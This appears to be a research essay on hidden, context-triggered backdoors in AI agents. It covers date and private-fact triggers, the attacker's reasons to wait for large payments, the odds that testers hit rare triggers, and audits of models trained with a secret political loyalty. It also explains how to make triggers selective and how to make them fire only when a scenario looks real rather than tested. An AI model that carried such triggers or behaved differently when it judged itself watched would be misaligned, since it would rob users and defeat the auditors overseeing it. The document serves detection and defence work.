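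A real agent also needs a way to learn the date. SilentCall's prompt supplied it, whereas OpenClaw's prompt gives only the time zone and leaves the agent to look up the time. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested which dates agents accept in two jobs, renewing a security certificate and respecting a ban on software changes. A false date in a note changed none of their decisions in 30 runs, because they could check the clock. When a tool returned a false time, they accepted it in all 15 runs. A tester could therefore probably simulate a future date by changing what the clock tool returns. This test might still miss a hidden behaviour that depends on something else in the input, and a date in a note might trigger a hidden behaviour even if the agent does not accept the date as true.

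A date alone is a poor way to single out one user. Before the date, nobody meets the condition, so the test hit rate and every user hit rate are zero unless a tester changes the date. Afterwards everyone meets it, including the testers, who could discover the behaviour within hours. A trigger that combines a date with a private fact, such as the user being a notary, would be harder to find. It would affect nobody until the date arrives, and only notaries after that.

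News events can also serve as triggers, though they are less predictable. As Pallakonda and colleagues describe it, *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) keyed hidden behaviours to headlines from after the model's training data ended. Such a trigger needs no clock, because an agent that reads its owner's email or the web will come across recent events anyway. Before release, testers have to invent future headlines. Once the model has been out for a while, real ones are easy to find, and any test that uses current news may set off the behaviour.

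A model can infer from unfamiliar news that time has passed, but this signal isn't specific to any one event. For an election, an attacker could more simply use the date, which is known years ahead in countries with fixed election dates. A year in the prompt worked for SilentCall, and a particular week might work too. A coup or a bank run is harder to target because the attacker doesn't know the date in advance, so the model would have to recognise the event from descriptions of it.

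Hidden behaviour can also start well after its trigger. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes language models in which an everyday word starts a delay, and the harmful behaviour appears only after the delay ends. On four standard language tasks, the behaviour then appeared about 99% of the time. A tester who happened to use the word would see nothing wrong at that moment. Ordinary model weights do not change between calls, so the delay needs a record of what happened earlier. A personal agent's memory file could hold that record, but these experiments did not use agents.

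### Balances, payments and elections remain untested

No published experiment seems to have measured the activation rate or selectivity of a language-model trigger keyed to the user's wealth, the size of a transaction or a political event. The results for cities and years do not fill this gap.

Researchers have mostly planted other kinds of triggers in agents. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reviews this work and describes triggers based on strings in the user's request, strings in material the agent reads, topics, and the date used in SilentCall. Some of Huang's agents transferred money, but the payment was the hidden behaviour, and its trigger did not depend on the balance.

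Current models can probably recognise a large payment, because the amount is often in a form field or a tool result and comparing two numbers is easy for them. It is less clear how reliably a hidden behaviour would use that comparison while the model was working on another task, or how it would handle several currencies and a balance spread over three accounts. Wealth would be harder still to recognise if the model had to infer it from purchases and travel plans. Experimenters could test all of this with invented accounts and a simulated bank, much as Huang and colleagues did for location.

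The closest experiment to a trigger on political events is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), in which models favour a particular politician by encouraging harmful acts. The models do this when there is evidence that the user holds extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, so the behaviour can be triggered at any time.

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) followed ordinary models, with nothing planted in them for the study, through the election. Researchers asked them about the candidates, the likely result and how groups of voters would answer exit polls. Many declined to predict a winner. When the researchers calculated the predictions implied by the exit-poll answers, they found that the same model could imply a Harris win on one question and a Trump win on another. Such inconsistency would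 make a small planted slant hard to detect in election week, because a tester would first need to know how much the answers normally vary.

### Why an attacker would wait

Each time a hidden behaviour appears, someone may notice. Suppose the chance of exposure is *p* each time and the attacker gains *g*. The expected number of firings, up to and including the one that exposes the behaviour, is 1/*p*, so the expected total gain is

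*g* / *p*

If *p* is 1%, about 100 firings are expected before discovery. They would yield 2,000 dollars in total at 20 dollars each, or 100 million dollars at 1 million each. The actual number of firings can vary widely, with an even chance of exposure by the 69th and a 37% chance that the behaviour survives all 100.

A constant *p* is unrealistic, because people investigate a $1 million loss much more thoroughly than a $20 loss. But even if the first large theft always leads to exposure, it brings in $1 million, 500 times the expected total from the small thefts. The small thefts would match that only if each had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of exposure. The Bybit code fired on its target once, and the thieves removed it within minutes.

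Small thefts also put the large ones at risk. Let *V* be what the attacker expects to gain in future if the behaviour stays secret. Firing now brings in *g* but carries a chance *p* of losing *V*, so it pays only if

*g* > *pV*

With *p* at 1% and *V* at 1 million dollars, the attacker should ignore anything below 10,000 dollars. This gives a reason for a threshold like the one in the event-stream code, although nobody knows how its author chose 100 Bitcoin. *V* grows with the number of people who run the model, because if one user discovers the behaviour and publishes it, the attacker can lose the income from all the other users. A popular model might therefore carry a more selective trigger than an obscure one.

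Waiting is also risky, because the large payment may never come or the owner may replace the model first. Replacement is a serious possibility when better open-weight models appear every few months. With the figures above, an attacker who will get at most one chance to steal a million dollars should still wait for it unless the probability that it comes is below 0.2%. At 0.2%, the expected value of waiting is 2,000 dollars, the same as the expected total from small thefts.

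An attacker can also use a plain date trigger to strike everyone at once instead of waiting for rich victims. If 50,000 copies of a model each take $20 on the same morning, the total is $1 million before anyone has time to publish a warning. This breaks the assumption behind *g*/*p* that firings happen one after another and exposure stops the rest.

Economists have studied a similar choice in markets where sellers depend on their reputations. In older models, such as those of Klein and Leffler (1981) and Shapiro (1983), the prospect of future income keeps a seller honest. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, apply the idea to AI agents that sell services and handle other people's money. In each period, an agent can earn a fee for honest work or take part of the money it handles and start again with a damaged reputation. Leaving out the cost of honest work and any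 deposit the agent has to put up, cheating brings in more than honesty in that period if

(θ − *f*)*v* > κ

Here *v* is the value of the business the agent handles, θ is the share it could steal, *f* is its fee as a share of *v*, and κ is the direct cost of starting again. With invented figures of 50% for θ, 1% for *f* and $50,000 for κ, cheating leaves the agent $45,100 worse off when it handles $10,000 and $440,000 better off when it handles $1 million. The break-even point is about $102,000.

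This comparison covers a single period. The full decision also includes the future income the agent would lose by cheating, which also grows with its reputation. Gatta and colleagues therefore find that a good reputation has opposing effects, because it gives the agent more to steal but also more to lose. Reputation protects customers less when the agent can easily get a new identity and quickly rebuild its business.

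The fit with hidden behaviour is imperfect. Gatta's agent makes a new decision in each period, whereas an attacker has to fix a trigger before release and guess what users will be worth. It also matters whose reputation is at risk. A large company that releases open weights could lose a great deal of future business if someone found a theft trigger in them, while an anonymous uploader can just open a new account. The company's reputation does not deter an outsider or rogue employee who plants a trigger, and it helps them by attracting users. Governments may value influence over an election more than any income, so a calculation in dollars may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

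Still, the model helps explain why good behaviour in the early months is weak evidence about a later, larger payment. Pallakonda and colleagues expect that the owner of a new agent may check each action at first, then let the agent act without approval as correct results accumulate. An owner who reviews every invoice in January but lets the agent pay them without review by June could lose more to a hidden behaviour and is less likely to catch it.

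## How likely testers are to meet the condition

Unless a model misfires, a tester can discover a hidden behaviour only by sending an input that meets its trigger. One test misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the test hit rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that all *m* of them miss is

(1 − ε)^*m*

For small ε this is close to e^(−*m*ε), so it depends on *m*ε, the expected number of hits. A 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 3/ε tests, because e^(−3) is about 5%. In Srivastava's example, where ε = 0.001, the first hit takes 1,000 tests on average, a 95% chance of a hit takes 2,996, and a 99% chance takes 4,606.

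A test that meets the condition helps only if the hidden behaviour appears and the tester recognises it. Researchers have found activation rates of 90% or more for city triggers, and at those rates the chance that the behaviour doesn't appear adds few extra tests. Failing to recognise it can matter more, because a tester who notices only one in ten pieces of subtly bad advice needs ten times as many tests as one who notices them all.

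Three thousand tests are easy to run, but ε can be far smaller than 0.001. Suppose that 1 test in 200 mentions a notary, 1 in 500 mentions Ghent and 1 in 1,000 involves a transfer above 250,000 euros. These frequencies are invented, and probably generous for an English-language test set. If the three facts are independent, then

ε = 1/200 × 1/500 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000

With 10,000 tests, the chance of a hit is 0.01%. A 95% chance would take about 300 million tests.

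The notary meets the condition far more often than testers do, because two of the three facts are always true for the notary. If the agent handles five sessions a day and large transfers occur in 1 in 1,000 of them, the same rate as in the tests, about 1.8 of the year's 1,825 sessions would meet the condition. The busier notary described earlier, with 60 such inputs a year, would meet it more than once a week. Even for the less busy notary, the user hit rate δ is 100,000 times ε.

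Even very large tests are unlikely to meet a condition this rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how OpenAI replays real ChatGPT conversations and has a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. If the notary's condition were as rare in those conversations as in the invented test set, the chance that any of them met it would be 1.3%.

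Privacy protection makes such a hit even less likely. The researchers removed identifying information and excluded conversations with file attachments, Enterprise traffic, and traffic from developers using the API. These steps are sensible, but they remove much of the private context that a trigger could use. Community testers usually can't get even the cleaned conversations, because labs cannot normally share private chats with outside researchers, as OpenAI explains on its alignment blog. Public chat collections are a partial substitute. Williams and colleagues found that one of them, WildChat, gave weaker but still informative predictions of how often models misbehave.

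### Correlated facts and similar testers

The figure of 1 in 100 million relies on the three facts being independent, which they probably aren't. In general,

ε = P(notary) × P(Ghent, given a notary) × P(large transfer, given a notary in Ghent)

Someone who writes a test about a notary may well choose a property sale as the subject, and a Belgian tester may well set it in Ghent. The overall frequencies of the three facts are the same in every row of this table:

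| How the facts combine in the tests | ε | Chance of a hit in 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 notary tests involves a large transfer | 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| In addition, 1 in 20 notary tests is set in Ghent | 1 in 40,000 | 22% |
| Every large transfer is by a notary in Ghent | 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% |
| No test contains all three facts | 0 | 0% |

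The hit rate cannot exceed the frequency of the rarest fact, here 1 in 1,000, but it can be zero. A test set that varies one thing at a time could easily produce this result. One part of the set might change the user's occupation, another the city, and a third the size of a payment. Each fact would then appear many times, but never in the same test as the other two.

The chance of a hit also depends on how much the testers' questions overlap. At an ε of 1 in 1 million, fifty testers who each ask 10,000 independently chosen questions have a 39% chance of at least one hit across their 500,000 tests. If all fifty use the same public benchmark of 10,000 questions, the chance is 1%, the same as for one tester. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same effect in groups of related test questions, where a group whose scores are perfectly correlated counts as one observation.

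Most cases lie between these extremes. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 294 independent ones. The correction is meant for averages, so it is only a rough guide to the chance that any test meets a rare condition. Similar users are no better than similar testers, even in large numbers. The trigger in event-stream, for example, went unnoticed through millions of downloads.

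Testers can ask a language model to invent varied users, but these users tend to be alike. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) compared personas played by eight models with a human reference group, and no model's personas varied as much as the humans did. Sampling more personas from the same model did not fix this. In free text, the models kept visible attributes such as gender and country but dropped age and social class. A tester who generates 10,000 users this way may therefore get far fewer than 10,000 distinct kinds of person.

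Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, compared repeating a prompt with varying the input. They planted backdoors in six open-weight models and tested each with 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke. Sending the same prompt up to ten times exposed a backdoor in 1 of 120 combinations of prompt and model. They then fed each answer back to the model as its next input, so that the text drifted from the original prompt. This exposed a backdoor in 19% of combinations and in five of the six models.

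The triggers in that experiment were short, blunt requests, such as to show login credentials. A chain that starts with a joke is much less likely to reach a notary in Ghent with a payment pending. All 20 starting prompts also failed on one of the six models. If each prompt had an independent 19% chance of success, this would happen on a given model only 1.4% of the time. One such failure among six models proves little, but it is what one would expect if different prompts tend to fail on the same model.

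### Testers who sample at random

Srivastava uses the miss formula to derive a limit on how accurately a black-box tester can estimate the risk to users. The tester receives either a safe model or one that differs from it only when a trigger is met, and does not know which. The tester then draws *m* inputs at random from a test collection.

With probability of at least (1 − ε)^*m*, none of the inputs meets the trigger, and the answers give the tester no way to tell the models apart. Yet the models differ in the risk they pose in use. That difference is at least δ*L*, where *L* is the gap in average harm between triggered and ordinary inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who cannot distinguish the models has to give the same estimate for both. The safest estimate lies halfway between the two risks and is wrong by δ*L*/2 in either case. Srivastava's proof is slightly looser and guarantees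 half of that, so for at least one of the two models the expected error is at least

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*

For the busier notary, δ is 1.5%. If *L* is 1, the true risk is 0 with the safe model and 1.5% with the other model. If ε is 1 in 100 million, the second factor is still 0.9999 after 10,000 tests, so the guaranteed error is about 0.37 percentage points. It falls to about 0.02 points after 300 million tests.

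The bound limits what random tests can rule out, and a better statistical analysis of the same answers cannot remove that limit. The bound is not evidence that a particular model has a trigger.

Forecasting methods face this limit too. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour under repeated sampling, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

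This method is useful for failures that become gradually more likely from one query to the next. But it assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which is untrue when the tests leave out the notary's circumstances. If the trigger is perfectly selective, the method also has nothing to extrapolate from, because the hidden behaviour adds nothing to the probabilities measured on ordinary queries.

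### Testers who choose each question

Few serious testers rely only on random sampling. They also follow up odd answers and try new ideas, which can be far more efficient. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with a procedure assumed to draw out harm 90% of the time from a risky model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. A single clean run then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts would if the risky model misbehaved on 1 prompt in 1,000.

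How much a tester gains by choosing prompts depends partly on whether failed attempts show what to try next. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself. The method keeps the prompts with the most extreme results and looks near them for more extreme ones. It found severe cases, and estimated how probable they were, with as few as 200 evaluations. This works because answer length varies by degree, so a somewhat longer answer shows which prompts to build on. A hidden behaviour that is either fully present or fully absent provides no such guidance.

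Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculated how much hints reduce the number of queries a tester needs in a simplified setting, and confirmed the numbers on trained image classifiers. The tester has a list of possible triggered models, each with its own working trigger, and must find the trigger for the model being tested. With 24 possibilities, a tester who learns only "hit" or "miss" may need 23 queries. If the classifier's wrong answers also differ from one another, the worst case falls to seven queries or even four, depending on how the wrong answers are arranged. With the best arrangement, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the list's length.

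An attentive tester who notices a misfire can learn where to look next. For a language model, the hint could be slightly odd advice to a notary in Bruges. This gives an attacker a further reason to want high selectivity.

Srivastava's second bound covers testers who choose every query, and it uses a trigger designed to give no hints. A random rule scatters the trigger across all possible inputs, so that each input meets it with probability ε whatever the tester has already learned. No strategy then beats blind guessing. The chance of any hit in *m* queries is at most *m*ε, and the worst-case expected error is at least

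(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε)

This bound starts with ε where the first one has δ. Because the scattering is random, notaries' inputs meet the trigger as rarely, on average, as the tester's do. At an ε of 1 in 100 million, the guaranteed error is at most 2.5 in a billion, which is negligible.

The result does not prove that a tester who is free to choose questions will miss a trigger aimed at notaries. A tester who suspects such a trigger can write tests as a notary in Ghent and make ε as large as they like. A wide gap between δ and ε can then remain only if the notary's inputs contain something that the tester does not know to include or cannot produce.

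### Private facts compared with a secret key

Srivastava represents the missing information as a cryptographic key called a trapdoor. Certain functions are believed to be easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without one. In the construction, every input has two parts, and the trigger is met when the function turns the second part into the first. Anyone with the trapdoor can make any input meet the trigger, so δ can be 1. A tester without it has to guess, and if each part is 128 bits long, a guess succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts.

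The tester must also be unable to run the function forwards. Otherwise the tester could pick any second part, compute the matching first part and send both. This condition is doubtful for an open-weight model, because the model has to compute the function to check its trigger, so the file the tester downloaded must contain the information needed to run it. A black-box tester would not look there, however. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a theoretical design without this weakness, in which the trigger works like a digital signature that the model can check but nobody can forge without the secret key.

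The three bounds share some assumptions:

- They concern models constructed to be as hard to test as possible. Srivastava says explicitly that they do not imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions.
- They assume perfect selectivity, which only some planted agents have come close to.
- They apply only to testers who see outputs, and inspecting a model's internals is a separate problem.

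The first bound also requires independent random tests, and the third relies on unproven cryptographic assumptions. The models always behave recognisably differently once the trigger is met, which is a simplification that favours the tester.

With a context trigger, nobody has to add a secret to the input, because the notary's own circumstances meet the condition. The trigger is harder to discover if those circumstances are hard to guess, but many private facts are easy to guess.

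Websites that used secret questions for account recovery learned that attackers can guess some personal facts. Google (2015) reported that an attacker with ten guesses had a 39% chance of naming a Korean-speaking user's city of birth and a 43% chance of naming their favourite food. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015), which studied Google's data, found that such questions are generally far less secure than the passwords people choose.

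A city trigger is even easier to search for, because a downloaded model has no lockout after ten wrong guesses. Belgium, for example, has fewer than 600 municipalities. Assuming 100 short tests a second, a tester could try each of them in the agent's profile field in about six seconds, though checking the answers would take longer.

Combining facts multiplies the work. With 400 occupations, 600 places and 10 ranges of payment, there are 2.4 million combinations, or almost seven hours of testing at the same speed. That is practical for a tester who knows which three kinds of fact to combine. But 30 kinds of fact would give 4,060 possible sets of three, and most testers would have no particular reason to start with the right one.

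Testers can save effort by putting many facts into one test. According to the *Semiconductor Design Verification Technical Plan* from NIST, the US standards institute, 71 tests are enough to cover all 1.33 billion three-way combinations of 1,000 yes/no variables. Each test sets all 1,000 variables at once, so it covers about 166 million combinations. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos used this method on simulated encryption hardware with malicious circuits triggered by patterns in the input. Circuits that depended on 8 of 128 input bits had 366 trillion possible trigger patterns. A set of 17,544 tests covered them all and triggered every such circuit the researchers tried, usually dozens of times. Random tests did about as well but did not guarantee full coverage.

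The method works so well on hardware because the inputs form a known list and each has only two values. Facts about a user are harder to list, and many have far more than two possible values. A profile normally gives one occupation and one home city, so each test can try only one of the 2.4 million combinations of occupation, place and payment. Covering them all takes at least 2.4 million tests, though the same tests can also cover combinations of other facts.

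NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports that most software failures involve one or two interacting factors, and that researchers have found none involving more than six. Testing all five- or six-way combinations is therefore close to exhaustive for accidental faults. But an attacker can deliberately design a trigger that requires seven facts, which such tests may miss.

Private context does start to resemble a key when it includes enough facts, or one fact that is specific enough. Ten facts with 20 possible values each have about 10 trillion combinations, which would take more than 3,000 years to try at 100 tests a second. An account number with ten free digits has 10 billion possible values, which would take about three years. The account number doesn't have to be secret. Everyone who pays the notary knows it, but a community tester has no reason to type it. A trigger can also depend on a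 record in the agent's memory that the test environment doesn't contain. This is one reason *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls exhaustive behavioural testing impossible.

These key-like triggers leave the attacker with fewer potential victims. An attacker who uses an account number must have picked the target in advance, as the Bybit thieves had. A trigger that requires ten facts might match one person or nobody. An attacker who wants to rob many strangers has to use a few common facts, such as an occupation and a large payment, and testers can try those if they think of them.

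## Whether testers can imitate the targeted user

A tester doesn't have to be a notary to catch a trigger aimed at notaries. A language model receives only the input, so if a tester in Toronto sends exactly what a notary in Ghent would send, to the same weights at the same settings, the possible answers and their probabilities are the same. In Srivastava's formula, z(x) depends only on x. A tester can therefore write "I am a notary in Ghent and I'm about to transfer 300,000 euros" and read the answer.

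This objection is sound, and attackers also rely on being able to imitate the targeted user. Huang and colleagues set off their Reykjavik trigger by editing one field of a system prompt, without anyone travelling to Iceland. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee points out that an attacker will often want to check that a planted behaviour works, so it has to be detectable to some extent. An attacker who plans to rob notaries, for example, probably isn't a notary and would have to imitate one to run that check.

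Testers also don't need to copy any particular person. They only need an input that makes z(x) equal 1. If the condition is that the profile contains "notary" and "Ghent" and the payment form shows more than 250,000, a two-word profile and an invented payment above that amount are enough. Imitation works well when testers can guess the condition and put everything it depends on into the input.

Showing that a model is safe for a targeted user is much harder than setting off a trigger. An imitation of the user can set off a trigger if it includes the facts the trigger uses, but ruling out triggers requires every fact that one might use, because the tester doesn't know which ones matter. A tester who writes "I am a notary in Ghent" leaves out the real notary's bank, clients, age, politics and years of email. If the trigger also depends on the bank, the model answers normally, and the tester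 can't distinguish it from a safe model.

### Where a pretend notary falls short

Testers would have to find the right combination of facts about the user, and three ordinary kinds of fact can already produce millions of combinations. They would also need records that support one another, as a real person's do. If the user is a notary, for example, the email signature gives the office, the calendar shows when the buyers will sign, and the payment carries the same reference as the deed. A trigger that relies on the model judging that "the user is about to pay for a client's house" might need several of these records, so typing a sentence that claims it might not be enough.

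A tester can invent the records too. A language model could write most of a fake mailbox in an afternoon, though someone would have to check that the names, dates and sums agree. But an invented notary won't appear anywhere outside the test, so an agent with web access that looks up the name in a public register will find nothing.

Live account data is more of an engineering problem. A balance normally comes from a tool, so a tester who only types "I have 400,000 euros in my account" doesn't reproduce the input a model receives when a banking tool returns that figure. A simulated bank can reproduce that input if its replies have the same fields and format as the real ones. Some agents accepted a false time from a clock tool, which suggests that models don't usually question such results.

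### An audit of models with a secret loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, by Lamerton and Roger, provides the most direct evidence on imitation. Its experiment gave auditors more and more information about what they were looking for. A *secret loyalty* is a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model, to encourage extreme acts such as political violence or sabotage in favour of one politician. The trigger is evidence that the user holds extreme views that would help that politician if the user acted on them. A supporter who is only discouraged gets ordinary advice about lawful campaigning, and an extremist who supports someone else gets a refusal.

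They measured the result on conversations that a different AI model had written:

| Model size (parameters) | Activation rate | Selectivity when the user's views aren't extreme | Selectivity when the user supports another politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

The activation rates come from 200 conversations per model. Another AI model labelled whether the behaviour had appeared, and its labels matched human labels in 45 of 50 cases. All five errors were false alarms, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower.

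Even so, 70% is well below the 90% or more that researchers have reached with city triggers. The condition here requires the model to judge a person's views, and the behaviour is open-ended. When Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to say one fixed sentence after one fixed phrase, it did so every time, after far less training.

They then audited the models with five levels of knowledge, using two kinds of test at each level. The first kind was five *static techniques*, which mostly try to get the model to confess. The auditor asks about a loyalty directly, writes the opening words of a confession for the model to complete, does the same in what looks like a private scratchpad, has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, or lets it write both sides of a conversation. The second kind was Petri, an automated auditor in which an AI model holds whole conversations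 with the model under test and can play a role.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Static techniques | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | 0–17% | No clear difference from untrained models |
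| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | 0–33% | Behaviour appeared in 40–50% of audits |

The ranges for the static techniques cover the three models and five techniques, with 30 answers for each pairing of model and technique. Each set of 30 came from ten prompts used three times each, so it gives less evidence than 30 independent tries would.

Surprisingly, the Level 3 auditors found nothing, even though they knew that the user had to show extreme tendencies and want to act on them in the real world. But they didn't know whom the user had to support. A tester who knows that a trigger involves notaries and large payments, but not that it requires Ghent, is in a similar position. The static techniques were also weak because a model can learn to behave in a certain way without learning to describe it.

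At level 4, the most successful technique was asking direct questions that named the politician, which drew out the loyalty in 10% of answers from the smallest and largest models and 17% from the middle one. Averaged over all five techniques, the rates were 3–6%. At a 5% rate, a tester would need about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, which would take an hour at most.

The harder problem would be recognising a true confession. Models under this kind of pressure often invent secret objectives that nobody gave them. Lamerton and Roger counted a confession only if it named the right politician, condition and behaviour, which they could check because they had planted all three. Across the whole study, an automated judge with the same criteria flagged 106 answers, and human review upheld 71. An outside auditor would have had to sort true confessions from invented ones without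 knowing the criteria.

### When the auditor knows everything

Level 5 is the fairest test of the role-play objection. Petri was instructed to play a supporter of the politician who was angry, disillusioned and willing to take extreme action. The behaviour appeared in 8 of 20 audits of the smallest model, 10 of 20 of the middle one and 8 of 20 of the largest, so a tester playing an extremist can set off a trigger meant for real extremists.

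However, the smallest model produced loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 audits even without a planted loyalty. It seems to have helped with extreme requests because it was weak and helped with most things. The version with the planted loyalty gave such answers less often, perhaps because its training included many refusals. An auditor who compared the two without knowing which was which would have been more likely to conclude that the original had the planted loyalty.

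A better comparison keeps the model the same and changes the name. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level-5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the real beneficiary. The real beneficiary stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the static techniques, the detection rate was 18% for the real beneficiary and 4–8% for the others. Each rate comes from only 50 attempts, so 18% against 8% is 9 successes against 4, which could be chance. At level 4, the behaviour appeared too rarely for the comparison to show a difference.

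Role-play also set off the behaviour less often than the prepared conversations did. Across the three models, the rate fell from about 70% to 43%. The drop was much larger in three more versions of the 7-billion model, which were trained on data with a smaller share of harmful examples. These versions activated in 56–65% of prepared conversations but in only 3 of 60 level-5 audits, even though the auditor knew the condition and the beneficiary and played the right kind of user. All 3 activations came from the same version.

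Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the hidden behaviour not generalising well beyond conversations like those in its training, and they expect that a well-resourced attacker could close it. If a tester posing as an extremist fails to trigger the behaviour because the conversation doesn't resemble the training data, a real extremist may fail for the same reason. An AI model wrote the prepared conversations, and no real users took part, so nobody knows whether a targeted person would see the behaviour 60% of the time or 5%. A more skilled attacker would presumably make it work for real users, and might also make it easier for role-players to trigger.

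### Why near misses make the condition narrower

The models' high selectivity came largely from *near-miss examples*, training conversations that resemble the target case but lack one part of it. To measure their effect, Lamerton and Roger trained another 7-billion-parameter model without them. Its activation rate was slightly higher, at 77%, but its selectivity fell from 98.5% to 78% when the condition was absent, and from 100% to 81% when the user supported a different politician.

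Several rules can fit the same training examples. If every training conversation has an extremist who wants to help one politician, the examples fit both "encourage extremists who want to help this politician" and "encourage extreme talk about this politician", and nothing in them favours the narrower rule. A near miss, such as an extremist who wants to harm the politician, fits only the broader rule, so training the model to refuse in that case teaches it to distinguish the two rules.

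The errors of the model without near misses follow this pattern. It showed the behaviour in 39% of conversations where the user's extreme views were directed *against* the politician, but in only 5% where the user had no extreme views. Among other politicians, it misfired most for those who resembled the real beneficiary. It showed the behaviour in 9 of 17 conversations for one politician and in none of 11 for another. Some of these may be false alarms, because the judge was least reliable on this group. Correcting for the judge's errors would lower the overall rate from 19% to about 13%.

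A condition this loose produces more of the misfires that can lead a tester to the trigger. In 100 near misses, such as questions from a pretend notary in Bruges, a model with 78% selectivity would misfire about 22 times, and one with 98.5% selectivity once or twice. A tester who examines every answer can therefore detect even a narrow trigger, but only after coming close to it. The static techniques found nothing at levels 1 to 3 in the looser model either, because testers using them asked the model about its loyalties and never acted out a situation that resembled the trigger.

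### Listing who would benefit

Since knowing the politician helped the auditors so much, testers could try every likely beneficiary in turn. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) argues that secret loyalties give defenders a starting point that accidental faults do not, because each one serves a specific party. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority names to test: senior officials of hostile states, officials of the United States and its allies who might misuse such a model, and the heads of AI companies. Including all technical staff with access to training systems would add another 500 to 2,000 lower-priority names. Banerjee considers either number small enough that "you just enumerate and test".

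For a short list and a known condition, this seems right. At 20 Petri audits per name, 25 names take 500 audits. But the tester doesn't know the condition, and has to test each name with each plausible condition:

number of audits = beneficiaries × conditions × audits per pair

With 100 conditions, an invented and fairly modest figure, testing 25 names takes 50,000 audits and testing 2,000 names takes 4 million. If each audit costs 50 cents, the short list costs $25,000 and the long one $2 million. Lamerton and Roger call this kind of search computationally prohibitive. That may be too pessimistic for the short list, since a government institute could easily pay $25,000 to check a model that millions of people use. But $25,000 is a lot for a volunteer, especially one who must repeat the search for each new model.

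Twenty audits per pair may also be too few. Suppose a tester investigates any pair for which the behaviour appears at least 5 times in 20. If the right pair activates in 40% of audits, as it did for two of the three main models, the tester will notice it 95% of the time. If it activates in 15%, the highest rate among the three versions with fewer harmful examples, that falls to 17%. False alarms are less of a worry if the model produces loyal-looking answers by chance in only 5% of audits. About 6 or 7 of 2,500 wrong pairs would then reach the threshold, and a second round of audits would clear most of them. With a model as compliant as the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, nearly every pair would reach the threshold.

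Listing likely beneficiaries also works better for political plots than for theft. Banerjee is mainly concerned with people who could corrupt a leading AI company's models and use them to seize power. But anyone can retrain and upload an open-weight model, and a thief who does so has no public name for testers to try. If the Ghent notary's agent redirects a payment, the money may go to an account opened the week before. Testers could instead list likely victims, starting with people who move large sums for others, such as notaries, company treasurers and estate lawyers. That list is longer and vaguer than a list of heads of state, but a notary with a large payment pending ought to be near the top.

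### Models that recognise tests

A pretend notary may have every fact right and still fail if the hidden behaviour also requires that the situation look real. Lamerton and Roger's instructions to the level-3 auditors listed this as part of the condition: there had to be evidence that the scenario was genuine and not a researcher's probe. In the formula for the notary's trigger, it adds a fourth factor:

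z(x) = z₁(x) × z₂(x) × z₃(x) × r(x)

Here r(x) is 1 if the input looks like real use and 0 if it looks like a test. When r(x) is 0, the occupation, the city and the payment make no difference. This may have caused some of the failures under role-play, but the experiment did not vary realism separately, so it can't show how many.

Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one conversation of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the strongest 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The four open-weight models scored 78–81%. The newest model in each closed family did best, and stronger ones have come out since, so current models are probably better at this. Li and colleagues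 treat their scores as an upper limit on what those models would notice unprompted, and they did not measure whether the models act on what they notice.

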